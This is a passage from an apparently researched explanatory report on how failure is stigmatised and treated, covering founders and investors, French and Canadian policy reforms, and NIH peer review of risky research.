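When one attempt in five succeeds, a failure should lower the forecast only a quarter as much as a success raises it, but when two in three succeed, a failure should lower it twice as much as a success raises it. This is another reason why failure was a worse sign among ordinary German businesses, most of which last for years, than among American companies trying to go public.

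In the figures from Gompers and colleagues, a success raised a founder's chance of succeeding next time by 9.4 points, from 20.9% to 30.3%. By the formula, a failure should lower the chance by about 2.5 points, from 20.9% to 18.4%. The failed founders whom investors backed again succeeded 21.8% of the time, perhaps because investors had screened them. The 21.8% estimate is also imprecise, and its margin of error only just includes 18.4%.

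Several failures in a row matter more than one, but the effect builds slowly. If able founders succeed 30% of the time and the rest 10%, as in the earlier example of a risky project, an untested founder has a 20% chance of success. That chance drops to 18.8% after one failure, 17.5% after two and 16.4% after three. An investor who gets back six times the investment from a success, and nothing from a failure, needs a chance of at least 16.7% to break even. That investor should still back a founder who has failed twice, but not one who has failed three times. If a success paid ten times the investment, no number of failures would push a founder below the break-even point, because the investor would need only a 10% chance and even the less able founders have that.

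A small drop in the forecast chance of success can still leave a founder with no funding. Suppose a fund can afford only one more company and must choose between an untested founder with a 20% chance of success and an otherwise identical founder who has failed once and has an 18.8% chance. It should always choose the untested founder. If it has enough money for both, it should back both. Failed founders' prospects therefore depend on how much money investors have as well as what they think of failure.

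Real founders always differ in other ways, and most of those differences matter more than one failure. Companies whose founders had persuaded an earlier backer to invest again had a 9-point advantage, about seven times the drop from 20% to 18.8%. A funder choosing between these two founders would probably learn more from calling the failed founder's previous investors than from the failure itself.

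## National differences in stigma and the effects of reducing it

Many people believe that Americans forgive failed founders and that Europeans and Japanese do not. To test this directly, researchers would need to follow similar failed founders in each country and record who hired or funded them. They have mostly relied instead on surveys about fear of failure, polls about whether failed owners deserve another chance, and the severity of bankruptcy law. All three can reflect factors other than stigma. Reforms that suddenly made failure less harmful to founders within one country are better evidence about causes, and two French reforms are especially informative.

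### Fear of failure

The Global Entrepreneurship Monitor (GEM), a yearly survey run by academic teams in about 50 economies, asks people whether fear of failure would stop them from starting a business. According to its *GEM 2025/2026 Global Report* (2026), this fear deters two in five adults. The table gives 2025 figures for three countries.

| Country | Fear of failure | Whom the figure covers | Adults starting or running a young business |
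|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 55% | All adults | 7.8% |
| United States | 42% | All adults | Nearly 20% |
| Luxembourg | 42% | Adults who see good business opportunities | 9.4% |

The Spanish fear figure comes from Capital Riesgo's *Spain's entrepreneurial ecosystem continues to strengthen*, and the Luxembourg figures come from Chronicle.lu (2026). The American rate of business activity is from Kelley, Shay and colleagues (2026), *GEM USA Report 2025-2026*.

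Luxembourg's fear figure covers only people who see an opportunity, so it is not strictly comparable with the other two. Such differences also make the global trend hard to follow. Global Entrepreneurship Monitor's *Entrepreneurship Fear of Failure on the Rise* (2025) reports that the share of people deterred by fear of failure rose from 44% in 2019 to 49% in 2024. The figure of two in five reported a year later may reflect a different way of counting more than a drop in fear.

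Even if the figures were comparable, fear would explain only part of the difference in business activity. Americans and Luxembourgers report the same level of fear, yet Americans are about twice as likely to be starting or running a young business. In Spain, the share of people intending to start a business within three years rose from 11.2% to 13.8% between 2024 and 2025, although fear of failure remained widespread.

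Fear of failure can also change faster than one would expect of a deep-rooted national attitude. Luxembourg had the highest level in Europe in the 2018/2019 Global Entrepreneurship Monitor (GEM) survey, when 51% of respondents said that fear would stop them. By 2025, the country's statistical office was describing its level of 42% as relatively low. *How much do entrepreneurs in different countries fear failure?* (Heber, 2015) gave GEM figures of 29.7% for the United States, 54.5% for Japan and 61.6% for Greece. If the American figures are comparable, fear there has risen by about 12 percentage points since then. Expert opinion also changes quickly. Kelley and colleagues report that American experts' average rating of how well social and cultural norms support entrepreneurship fell by 10% in 2025, after rising notably the year before.

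The question's main weakness is that it doesn't identify what people are afraid of. One person may fear losing a house, another may fear disappointing their parents, and a third may have an excellent job that would be hard to get back. Another weakness is that the respondents are potential founders, who may misjudge how evaluators would treat them. In Luxembourg in 2018/2019, fear deterred 56% of women and 46% of men, but the callback experiments gave no sign that recruiters treat female founders worse than male ones, though those experiments took place in the United States.

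### Second chances and public records

Opinion polls measure stigma more directly when they ask people what they think of failed founders. Simmons et al. combined answers to such questions from Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion poll, with World Bank indicators of how much information about businesses each country makes public. They reasoned that disapproval can do little harm if nobody can find out that a founder has failed, so failed founders should fare worst where people disapprove of failure and public records reveal it.

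Simmons and her colleagues used Global Entrepreneurship Monitor data on 2,607 failed entrepreneurs in 23 countries to test how disapproval and disclosure of failure related to what these people did next. Where both were highest, failed entrepreneurs were less likely to start another business. In some other settings, the combination was associated with more new attempts. Simmons and her colleagues suggest that stigma can provoke defiance. Another possible explanation is that employers can also read the records of failure, so some failed owners may start again because they can't find a job.

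Attitudes to failure and disclosure rules vary only between countries, so the study has 23 cases for measuring their effects rather than 2,607. Countries that disapprove of failure and make it public may also have weaker job markets or more cautious banks, and with so few cases, it is hard to separate these causes.

The study counts only people who left a business because it was unsuccessful, for example because it lacked customers, profit or finance, so it avoids the common mistake of treating every closure as a failure. Most closures may not be failures in this sense. Among American entrepreneurs who had closed a business in the 2025 survey, only just over a third blamed a lack of profit or an inability to get finance. For the same reason, the latest Global Entrepreneurship Monitor report's finding that people who have left a business are more likely to start one is limited evidence about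 founders who failed. Many of the people who left had not failed, and people who have founded a company probably like doing so more than most people would.

Another drawback of polling the general public is that most respondents will never lend to a founder or hire one, so they can approve of second chances without taking any risk themselves.

Bankruptcy law is easier to compare across countries than stigma, since anyone can look up how long a bankrupt person remains liable for old debts. Simmons and her colleagues cite Armour and Cumming (2008) for the finding that the severity of the law affects how many people become entrepreneurs. They also cite Acharya and Subramanian (2009), whose work suggests that laws favouring creditors may reduce innovation in technological industries. But bankruptcy law directly affects only founders whose debts outlive their companies, and many of the failed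 founders in the American career data had just stopped raising money or sold their company for little. Comparing laws also leaves out private contracts. A founder whose company has limited liability can still lose a house after personally guaranteeing its loan.

Gentler treatment of debtors can also make borrowing more expensive. In 2005, Italy made it easier for struggling firms to renegotiate their loans. The economists Cahn, Girotti and Landier report that Rodano et al. (2016) found that interest rates rose and investment fell after the change. Landier's model would lead one to expect effects like these when failure becomes less painful for the borrower.

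### Law and job markets behind the culture

Imagine two countries where nobody thinks less of a failed founder. In the first, a company's debts end with the company, and people who lose their work find a new job in two months. In the second, founders personally guarantee loans of €50,000, and people need a year to find a job, whatever they did before. If each month without work costs €3,000, failure costs a founder €6,000 in the first country and €86,000 in the second. People surveyed in the second country would report far more fear of failure, and visitors might well attribute this to its culture.

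*Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?* (Hombert, Schoar and colleagues, 2020) reports that in 2002 about 32% of unemployed people in France had been out of work for less than three months, compared with 45% in the United Kingdom and more than half in the United States and Canada. Since French people tended to stay unemployed longer, a French founder had more to fear from failure even if employers treated failed founders fairly.

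The same insolvency law applies throughout Spain, so comparing its regions holds the law roughly constant. The Observatorio del Emprendimiento (Red GEM España) (2026) surveyed 30,879 people in May and June 2025 and found that fear of failure limited more than half the population in every region except Catalonia and the Basque Country. Local culture might explain the difference, but so might the job market, since both regions are richer than most of Spain.

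The Canary Islands are evidence against a purely cultural explanation. They and Catalonia were the Spanish regions most favourable to entrepreneurship in 2025. People in the Canaries saw more opportunities, felt more capable of running a business and regarded it as a legitimate career. Yet fear still held back more than half of them, which suggests that people can admire entrepreneurs without being able to afford a failure.

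Law and culture also influence each other. Voters who disapprove of failed founders may support harsh laws, and people who live under harsh laws may come to see failure as shameful. The earlier invented example of risky and safe projects showed that forgiving and unforgiving markets could both persist without any difference in values. Cross-country comparisons are poorly suited to separating these effects, so sudden changes in the rules are especially useful.

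### France stops marking failed managers

Until September 2013, a French banker who looked up a company manager in the central bank's database saw a code beside the manager's name. The code was 000 for someone with no recent failures. If a court had liquidated a company while the manager was its legal representative, the code became 040 for three years. The code was 050 for two liquidations and 060 for three or more.

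In September 2013, the government abolished the 040 code, and managers with a single liquidation went back to 000. Fleur Pellerin, then the minister for small businesses, wrote in March 2014 that the code had been the "totem" of the stigma of failure. About 140,000 people, 2.4% of all managers in the database, lost the code at once and were told by letter.

The reform made these failures less noticeable, but bankers could still find out about them. For a few euros, they could open another page of the same database and see which companies a manager had run and whether a court had liquidated them. The reform even extended this history from three years to five.

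In *Entrepreneurship and information on past failures*, Cahn, Girotti and Landier (2021) used the reform to measure the mark's effect. Some failed managers lost the mark after one year and some after two because of the reform, while earlier ones had carried it for the full three. The researchers compared these groups at the same length of time after failure, because people may need a few years to recover or find a new idea, which would make a simple comparison of founders before and after they lost the mark misleading. They also adjusted for the state of the economy and for managers' age, sex and nationality.

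Removing the mark raised failed entrepreneurs' chance of starting a new business by at least 19%. The working-paper version, *Entrepreneurship and Information on Past Failures* (Cahn, Girotti and Landier, 2017), reports that a typical failed manager had a 0.67% chance of starting a company in any quarter, and that removing the mark added 0.15 percentage points. For every thousand failed managers, that means about 33 new starts a year instead of 27.

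The code had also harmed healthy companies. About 16% of managers ran more than one firm, and when one of their firms failed, the code affected how banks treated the others. Once the code was gone, the surviving firms borrowed more, paid lower interest rates and invested more in plant. They also began dealing with more banks, which would make sense if their existing bankers remembered the failure anyway and only new ones had relied on the code.

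### Why bankers reacted to the code

These results help answer the earlier question of whether evaluators infer something about a person's ability or punish the breaking of a norm. The reform affected restarts more among younger entrepreneurs, who have shorter records, so a single failure should change a banker's estimate of them more. It also affected surviving firms' borrowing more in industries where individual managers make the most difference to profits. A general dislike of people who fail would not obviously produce either pattern.

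Cahn and colleagues found that the mark restricted lending most in industries where firms fail often. This is harder to square with the simplest theory of inference, since in Landier's earlier model failure carries less stigma the more common it is. The likely explanation is that lenders consider more than the founder's ability. If a business is already close to the limit of what a bank will accept, even a small extra risk can change the decision.

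If bankers had simply been drawing the best inference, they would also have paid a few euros to recover the missing information, but evidently many did not. Cahn and his colleagues compare this with research on restaurant hygiene scores, which affected customers much more when restaurants had to display them in the window than when customers had to ask for them.

They also calculate whether banks were wrong to ignore the information. About 2.5% of entrepreneurs had failed recently, the median firm's debt was €54,000, and a past failure added roughly 2 percentage points a year to the risk of another, or 10 points over a five-year loan. A bank that never checked would therefore lose at most 2.5% × €54,000 × 10%, or €135 per borrower. They conclude that banks may be right not to check. But €135 is far more than the price of checking, so the argument works only if real losses are much lower than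 this maximum or a banker's time is expensive.

French bankers became more lenient toward failed founders because a warning no longer appeared on the first page they opened. This suggests that evaluators may become more forgiving without being persuaded to think differently about failure.

### Whether the extra restarts were good ones

Failed entrepreneurs who restarted did create riskier companies. In the working paper, the typical company had a 0.65% chance per quarter of failing or being in court proceedings. If its manager had failed within the past year, the chance was 0.79 percentage points higher, or more than double. The extra risk did not fade over the five years studied. This is consistent with the German evidence that previously failed founders' businesses close sooner than first-time founders' businesses.

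But this compares managers who had failed with managers who hadn't, so it doesn't show that the reform lowered the quality of restarts. Showing that would require comparing people who restarted only because the mark was gone with people who would have restarted anyway, and the researchers had too few detailed accounts from new firms to do this. In the available accounts, companies started by managers who still carried the mark were the least productive at first and also had less bank debt. After six years, productivity did not differ significantly between the firms of managers who had failed and those of managers who hadn't. However, the accounts cover only firms with a turnover above €750,000, and the weakest firms would have closed within the six years.

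Carrying the mark was associated with 0.36 points more failure risk per quarter, beyond the effect of the earlier failure. Cahn and his colleagues think that banks restricted credit to marked managers and so made their next failure more likely. If so, the bankers' pessimism was partly self-fulfilling. A simpler explanation is that managers who failed again kept a mark for longer, so the marked group would contain more repeat failures even if the mark did no harm.

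Making restarts easier could also attract less capable founders. *A Market for Lemons in Serial Entrepreneurship?* (Nielsen and Sarasvathy, 2016) studied all one-time starts and restarts in Denmark from 1980 to 2007 and concluded that there was a "market for lemons" among founders who try again, the economists' term for a market in which poor-quality goods drive out good ones. If the same is true elsewhere, a policy that only increases the number of restarts will do little to bring back the capable founders who have moved on.

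Forgetting past failures may cost other borrowers money. Cahn and his colleagues argue that in France this cost was at most a few euros each, because founders with clean records could always pay for a banker to check. The studies of consumer credit that they review are less reassuring. Bos and Nakamura (2014) found that when Sweden shortened how long lenders could see a default, lenders supplied less credit overall and borrowers became more likely to default. After Colombia erased records of past defaults, González-Uribe and Osorio (2014) found that borrowers with clean records borrowed less and changed banks less often. Musto (2004) found that deleting negative information improved people's credit standing at first but eventually left it worse than before. These policies removed information, whereas the French one only made it less convenient to find.

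### Insurance for unemployed founders

An earlier French reform gave founders more to fall back on without changing the information banks and employers had about them. Before the reform, unemployed people who started a business lost their remaining unemployment benefits, even if the business soon failed. An agreement that took effect in July 2001 let them keep their claim for up to three years, and the authorities began to publicise it in 2002. If the business earned less than the benefits would have paid, founders could also receive the difference.

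Suppose someone is entitled to €1,200 a month. If their business brings in €500, they now receive another €700. If it brings in €2,000, they receive nothing extra. If it closes, they can return to €1,200 for as long as their entitlement lasts. Under the old rules, they would have had only the €500, and nothing once the business closed. The reform gives no new financial reason to start a business to people who are certain they will earn €2,000 or certain they will earn €500. It helps people whose business might do well but who couldn't support themselves if it didn't.

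Hombert and colleagues had no obvious group of unemployed people outside the reform to use as a comparison, so they compared industries. Unemployed people usually start very small firms, often as sole proprietors. The researchers therefore expected the reform to matter most in industries where sole proprietors had made up a large share of new firms before the reform. They compared the quarter of industries with the largest share to the quarter with the smallest.

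The number of new firms rose by 14 percentage points more in the most exposed industries than in the least exposed. This difference doesn't measure how much the reform raised the total for France. The estimate also depends on the two groups otherwise growing in parallel, and they might not have, because the technology bubble had just burst. The result remained when the researchers allowed each industry its own trend and accounted for its sensitivity to the business cycle. The industries with the largest increases were also those where more unemployed people had become founders.

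A safety net might have attracted people with little talent for business. According to Hombert and his colleagues, this should happen if people differ greatly in ability and know how able they are, because the least able will have been staying away and insurance will bring them in. If people are more alike and fear of bad luck holds them back, insurance will bring in many more founders who are about as good as the existing ones.

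The results supported the second possibility. The new firms started smaller, but failure rates, hiring and growth did not change significantly in the most exposed industries relative to the least exposed. The founders were about as well educated as before and slightly more optimistic about growth. This is consistent with the higher risk among restarted companies, because the insurance was open to people who had never run a business, while the 2013 reform concerned only founders who had already failed.

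The reform created few net jobs, because the new firms took workers and customers from small existing ones, where employment fell by 2.6%. The benefit came mainly from productivity, since the new firms produced about €7,000 more per worker each year than the firms they displaced.

Other countries might see a smaller effect than France, which had an unusually large pool of skilled unemployed people and old rules that strongly discouraged them from starting businesses. France also had few new corporations to begin with, at 2.8 per thousand inhabitants in 2004 compared with 9.8 in the United Kingdom.

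A Canadian reform protected people's old jobs instead of their benefits. It extended the leave that women could take after giving birth, so that they could return to their employer after up to a year. Gottlieb, Townsend and Xu (2016) found that the longer leave led more women to become self-employed, and that their firms were no less likely than others to create jobs. A right to return is about as good a fallback as a founder could have, because someone whose firm fails doesn't have to persuade a new employer to hire them. But some of the effect may have come from the extra time that longer leave gave new mothers to plan a business.

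### What changes first

People responded quickly to these reforms by starting companies. The French government pays a separate subsidy to unemployed people who start firms, and the number of recipients began to climb in 2002, when officials were publicizing the new insurance, even though the economy was slowing. Failed managers who lost the 040 code early also started new companies early.

There is much less evidence that founders became bolder. If the insurance had led them to choose riskier projects, more of the new firms would probably have failed and a few would have grown very fast. Failure rates did not rise, and average growth did not change. Average growth can stay the same even when results vary more, but many of these founders were starting one-person businesses, which leave little room for risky projects. The insurance seems to have led more people to start ordinary businesses.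 The research on venture capitalists who tolerate failure deals more directly with ambition, but it is also inconclusive.

Only the 2013 reform changed evaluators' judgments, and it did so by changing what bankers could easily see. The theory of two stable patterns describes a slower process, in which evaluators become more lenient because capable people have begun to take risks and fail. Neither French study tests for this. A test would have to measure how banks and employers treated a typical failed founder several years after the number of founders had grown.

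The claim that more people try when failure goes unpunished is mainly about people who have not yet failed. Cahn and his colleagues raise only the possibility that abolishing the 040 code encouraged some of them. The insurance and the Canadian leave are more direct evidence for the claim, and both worked by guaranteeing people an income or a job, regardless of what others thought of their failure.

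## How scientific funders treat risky research

Grants support biomedical laboratories much as venture capital supports start-ups. They pay for staff and materials, and often for the salary of the scientist who runs the laboratory. A scientist who loses a grant may have to dismiss people or close the laboratory. The NIH, the largest American funder, provided 27% of the country's biomedical research money in 2012. NIH officials often say they want high-risk, high-reward research, but many scientists say NIH reviewers punish it. In FQxI's *Risky Business*, Carl Bergstrom describes a stand-off in which researchers say agencies won't fund risky work and agencies say researchers won't propose it.

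### Which grants the NIH renews

*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) tested the scientists' complaint on R01 grants, the NIH's main support for independent laboratories. An R01 typically lasts three or four years, after which its holder can compete for another term. The study covered 103,164 grant terms from 1980 to 2015, held by 37,222 scientists. The NIH renewed 45% of these terms.

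Nobody agrees on how to measure risk in science, so Azoulay and Greenblatt used four measures, all based on the papers that came out of a grant:

- **Extreme outcomes:** the gap in citation rank between the grant's most-cited and least-cited papers.
- **Disruption:** how far later researchers cite the grant's most disruptive paper without also citing the older work it built on.
- **Pivoting:** the share of pairs of subject keywords that the scientist had not used in the previous five years.
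- **Standing out:** the share of keyword pairs that appear in no other funded proposal from the same review panel and NIH institute that year.

They then compared scientists of the same sex, career age and type of degree, with similar citation records and past NIH funding, at similarly well-funded institutions. They also allowed for the year, the length of the grant and the panel that reviewed it. The table shows how renewal rates differed, in percentage points, from those of grants in the middle of the range. The last column compares the two extremes again, for scientists who had also published similar numbers of papers in similarly prominent journals.

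| Measure of risk | Least risky tenth | Riskiest tenth | Gap | Gap at similar output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 | 4.3 |
| Disruption | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| Pivoting | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Standing out | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

On every measure of risk, the NIH renewed the riskiest grants less often than the safest ones. This penalty has changed little over time and appears across the NIH's institutes.

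The largest gap, for disruption, is less impressive than it looks because most of it comes from the high renewal rate of an unusual group of grants, those whose most disruptive paper ranked in the bottom tenth of all biomedical papers that year. Among grants with similar output, the most disruptive were renewed about as often as those in the middle. The measure of extreme outcomes is skewed by how many papers a laboratory publishes. A laboratory that publishes twenty papers will usually have a wider gap between its best and worst than one that publishes two, even if both do the same kind of work.

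A grant may also end because its holder didn't want to renew it. Azoulay (2023), in *Scientific risk-taking and grant funding*, acknowledged that public data cannot separate refused renewals from grants that lapsed when scientists changed interests or left academia. The later paper argues that most scientists do apply for renewal, on the grounds that 34.5% of renewal applications succeeded in 2015, close to the 35.9% of grants in the sample that won renewal that year. But someone who has moved to a new subject has good reason to seek a new grant instead of renewing the old one, which could explain part of the penalty for pivoting.

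Azoulay and Greenblatt report that the penalty was just as large when the scientist had proposed the change of direction in the original application. Readers can't check this from the appendix, which gives the same estimates and sample size for that group as for the full sample, apparently by mistake.

### Penalties for risk and penalties for failure

These results concern a penalty for taking risks, not for failing. A scientist whose bold project succeeded might still lose a grant because reviewers thought the next step too uncertain. The researchers also excluded grants that produced no papers, which are the clearest failures. For the remaining grants, a rarely cited paper has to serve as the proxy for a failed project, although most failed projects are probably never published.

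In the current abstract, Azoulay and Greenblatt define risk-taking as choosing in advance to put effort into a project whose range of possible outcomes is wider or less well understood than that of the alternatives. Their measures fit this definition only partly, because they are based on what scientists later published. The measure of extreme outcomes would misclassify a cautious project that produced one surprise hit as risky and a bold project that produced two forgettable papers as safe.

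The last column of the table compares scientists with similar output, which removes any penalty that arises because risky projects yield fewer or less prominent papers. This gives a rough hint of how much of the penalty is for poor results. For extreme outcomes, the gap shrinks by more than half, which fits with reviewers reacting largely to disappointing output. For pivoting, the gap grows, so reviewers don't seem to be marking down scientists who pivot merely for publishing less. But output depends on ability and luck as well as risk, and Azoulay and Greenblatt warn that controlling for it can introduce bias. They present their results as associations and do not claim that risk-taking caused the NIH to refuse renewal.

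To isolate the penalty for failure, researchers would need to compare successful and failed projects that reviewers had judged equally risky at the start. They would also need to know why the failed projects failed. They could study scientists who narrowly lost a race to publish the same discovery. Two laboratories might do equally good work on the same protein, and one might finish a month later because a machine broke down. If the slower laboratory then lost its funding, its reviewers would be punishing it for a delay that was weak evidence of the scientists' ability.

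The NIH's internal records would make such a study easier, because they include rejected applications and average review scores. They don't include individual reviewers' scores, which the agency destroys to protect the reviewers' confidentiality.

Funders have a reason to look at results even if they want scientists to take risks. After a project fails, they often can't tell whether it was a good long shot, a poor idea, or idleness, so a funder who renewed every unsuccessful grant would be paying for all three.

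### The larger penalty for new investigators

Scientists on their first R01 lost more by taking risks than established scientists did. Their chance of renewal was 1.6 percentage points lower for every 10 percentile points between the citation ranks of their best and worst papers, compared with 1.2 for established scientists. It was 2.5 percentage points lower for every 10-point increase in the share of keyword pairs that nobody else on the panel's list was using, compared with 1.4. The differences between the two groups were smaller and statistically weaker for disruption and pivoting.

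Among senior scientists, members of the US National Academy of Sciences seem to have gained by standing out, but there are too few of them to estimate the gain precisely.

Azoulay and Greenblatt consider it perverse to penalise new investigators more than established ones for risky research. Trying a risky project is more informative when reviewers know little about the scientist, so a funder should be more willing to pay for it. That is sensible advice for choosing projects, but reviewers also judge people, and a poor result reveals more about someone with a short record, as it does with young French entrepreneurs. The heavier penalty could therefore come from ordinary inference and still deter the scientists with the most time left to follow up a discovery.

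Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty separately from risk, as the share of keyword pairs that had first appeared in any biomedical paper within the previous three years. More novel grants were more likely to be renewed, and the difference was about as large as the one by which risky grants were less likely to be renewed. Novel work is not always risky. For example, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's proposal that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers contradicted decades of medical opinion, but they could test it fairly directly, and Marshall swallowed the bacteria himself. A funder can therefore support much novel work while avoiding projects that will probably fail.

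It is harder to establish whether the NIH penalises risk too much. If reviewers hold risky proposals to a higher standard, the risky proposals that get funded should do better than average. Among renewed grants, patents did cite the most disruptive group's papers about twice as often as the middle group's, and about 55% more often among grants with similar output. But the group's advantage in extreme outcomes disappeared among grants with similar output. Like the comparison of failed and first-time founders, this test uses averages, so it doesn't show how narrowly rejected proposals would have done.

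### Averages and divided reviewers

Part of the caution may come from the way agencies combine reviewers' opinions. At the NIH, about twenty panel members score a proposal from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The agency averages the scores and funds proposals roughly in order until the money runs out. Staff depart from that order only about 5% of the time. A proposal that everyone finds quite good will therefore beat one that half the panel loves and the other half thinks is hopeless.

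In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked scientists how they would use reviewers' scores. In the main experiment, 313 biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants ranked proposals in groups of four. For each proposal, they saw a real project title, scores from thirty invented reviewers, and the scores' average and spread. They could also read the abstract. Carson et al. assigned the scores at random, so they could separate the effect of disagreement between reviewers from that of the proposal itself.

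The scientists cared most about the average, but they also preferred proposals that divided reviewers. They would accept an average score 0.1 points worse in return for an increase of 1 in the variance, which measures how widely scores are spread. Suppose one proposal gets a 4 from every reviewer, while another gets a 2 from half of them and a 6 from the rest. Both average 4, and the NIH's formula treats them as equal. But the second has a variance of 4, so these scientists would value it as if its average were 0.4 points better.

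Scientists were more willing to back a divisive proposal when it was close to their own research. This differs from some earlier studies, which support a common worry among critics of peer review that experts are the harshest judges of bold ideas in their own field.

In a second experiment, 250 scientists chose four projects to fund and then learned that they could afford only three. They tended to drop the more divisive ones. When they learned instead that they could afford five, they didn't noticeably favour divisive projects for the extra place.

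Carson and colleagues estimate that using the specialists' preferences would change about 10% of funding decisions when budgets are tight, and that using the whole sample's preferences would change about 5%. These changes are modest, and the experiment can't show that they would be improvements. Reviewers may disagree because an idea is radical, or because the proposal is badly written and some of them misunderstood it. The participants had no real money to spend, and only 9% of the scientists who received an invitation finished either study. All the participants had won NIH grants, so they may be more confident than most scientists that a divided panel has overlooked something good.

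Changing the formula would also leave reviewers scoring as cautiously as before. In mock evaluations, *Peer review* found that a proposal's risks predicted reviewers' scores more strongly than its strengths did. The reviewers' own tolerance for risk did not predict their scores, so choosing bolder reviewers might not help much.

### Manso's theory of paying for exploration

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models how a funder or employer should reward someone it wants to try something new. In each of two periods, the person can use a proven method with a known chance of success or a new one whose chance is unknown. Like a founder who can return to a job, the person can abandon the new method if it fails, which is part of its appeal.

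Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proven method succeeds half the time. A new method has a 40% chance of being sound. If it is sound, it always works, and if not, it never does.

| | Proven method throughout | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success in the first period | 50% | 40% |
| Chance of success in the second period | 50% | 70% |
| Expected number of successes | 1.0 | 1.1 |

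The new method has a 40% chance of being sound. In the other 60% of cases, the scientist returns to the proven method, which works half the time, bringing the total to 70%. Trying the new method first is better overall, but it is more likely to fail at the start. If one failure would end the grant, the scientist has a better chance of keeping the laboratory open with the proven method. If the funder guarantees both periods and rewards success in the second, the new method becomes the better choice.

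The later reward is essential because a scientist with guaranteed money and no extra pay for results could do no work at all. In this example, someone who does nothing has no chance of a late success, so rewarding late success encourages effort as well as exploration. Manso concludes that the best scheme tolerates early failure, and may even reward it, while paying well for long-term success.

The scientist also needs to learn quickly whether the new method works. Someone who tried it for one period and then returned to the proven method without learning the result could expect only 0.9 successes, fewer than if they had used the proven method throughout. And the funder has to make its promise before the work begins, because a scientist who expects the funder to go back on it after a failure will stick with the proven method.

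In the earlier models of stigma, an evaluator learns about a person's ability from a failure, whereas in Manso's theory everyone mainly learns whether the method works. The funder therefore loses little by keeping the person on. If a failure also suggests that the scientist is less able than the funder thought, the funder loses more by promising to keep them on, because it will sometimes be paying someone it would now prefer to replace. It may still want to make the promise.

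### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

The main test of Manso's theory in science compares the NIH with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American philanthropy. The institute chooses scientists instead of projects and lets them change direction. At the time of the study, it appointed them for five years, was lenient at the first review, and phased out its support if it did not renew them. The NIH's R01 grants were usually shorter and tied to a particular project, and their funding could stop abruptly. The institute has since extended its appointments to seven years, saying that stable support lets researchers take more risk.

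*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on NIH grants. It weighted the comparison group to resemble the Howard Hughes investigators before their appointment. After their appointment, the investigators published an estimated 39% more papers than the comparison group, and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also had 35% more flops, defined as papers that did worse than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment.

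The flops weaken the explanation that the institute merely picked scientists who were about to do better work, since we would then expect more hits and fewer flops. The investigators also moved into new subjects more often, as the theory predicts.

But the number of flops rose by about as much as total output, so the share of papers that flopped hardly changed, while the share that became major hits rose by about 40%. The investigators seem to have produced hits more often without the higher failure rate expected from riskier work. However, projects that collapsed without producing a paper would not appear in these figures, so the investigators may have taken more risks than their publications show.

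The comparison also doesn't show which part of the programme made the difference. Howard Hughes investigators had longer horizons and a gentler first review, but they also received generous funding, detailed feedback and a famous name that could attract talented students. The institute might also have noticed promise that didn't show up in citation records. It is much the same problem to tell whether patient venture investors encourage companies to be inventive or pick ones that already are. The institute encourages more risk than the NIH, but as Azoulay and Greenblatt point out, that doesn't necessarily mean NIH reviewers punish risk.

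### Scientists who narrowly missed a grant

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) studied setbacks that were partly due to chance by comparing junior scientists whose R01 applications scored just below the funding threshold with others who scored just above it. The two groups had similar records beforehand, so small differences in reviewers' opinions largely decided who got the money.

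A near miss increased a scientist's chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system by more than 10%. Some of these scientists probably left research, but others may have moved abroad, joined companies or relied on other funders. The researchers could not distinguish these cases using NIH records.

The near-miss scientists who stayed went on to do better than the narrow winners. Over the next five years, about 16% of their papers were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with about 13% for the winners. To check whether this was only because weaker near-miss scientists had dropped out, Wang, Jones and Wang removed enough of the weakest performers from the winners to match the extra departures. The near-miss group was still ahead, so they suggest that the setback itself may have improved the work of those who persevered.

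This is encouraging for rejected scientists, but it isn't a reason to reject more of them, because someone who left after a few unlucky review scores might have done excellent work with the grant. The study also doesn't show that later evaluators forgave the rejection. They may not have known about it, since scientists don't list unsuccessful applications on their CVs.

Losing one grant also doesn't always leave a scientist without funding. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a 2011 study by Jacob and Lefgren, which found that winning an NIH grant led to only about one extra publication over five years, partly because unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere. The near-miss scientists who stayed may have had other funding that those who left lacked.

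The setback in this study also came before the proposed work had begun. A rejected applicant can take the same idea to another funder, whereas someone whose project has failed has spent years on it and needs a new idea. The near-miss results are therefore better evidence of how people cope with disappointment than of how funders treat a failed project.

### Programmes that promise to accept risk

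Some funders set aside money for research that ordinary panels might reject. In 2021 the NIH made 106 awards through its high-risk programmes, worth $329 million over five years. These awards amounted to less than 2% of what it spent on R01s and similar grants. The NIH also offers the R21, a smaller and more common grant for exploratory work. Stephan and Franzoni, writing for Brookings (2023), doubt that R21s encourage much risk, because they are short and scientists often use them to prepare an R01 application. A scientist who needs publishable results for the next application has good reason to choose a project that will produce them quickly.

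A few foundations give each reviewer a "golden ticket" that secures funding for one proposal, so the other reviewers can't veto it. Carson and colleagues cite research in which one negative review cut a proposal's chance of funding from about 55% to 25%, even when its other reviews were very good. But in their own experiment, scientists gave low and high scores about equal weight. If that is typical, counting disagreement between reviewers in a proposal's favour might achieve much of what a golden ticket does.

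Golden tickets and special programmes change which projects get funded at the start. Manso's theory also requires patience afterwards, which has been studied much less. Azoulay has proposed that the NIH choose some new R01 holders at random and promise them one to five extra years of funding. If they then attempted bolder work than other grantees, the extra years would probably be the reason, since their grants would otherwise be the same. He also suggested exempting some grantees from annual progress reports, and telling others in advance that they could apply for renewal without preliminary data.

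More recent work has not settled which designs are best. *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025, revised January 2026) still describes the subject as needing further study. A funder could go further than Azoulay's proposals by testing failure tolerance directly. It could promise a random half of its grantees a second term regardless of their results, then compare which projects the two groups chose and what they had achieved after ten years.

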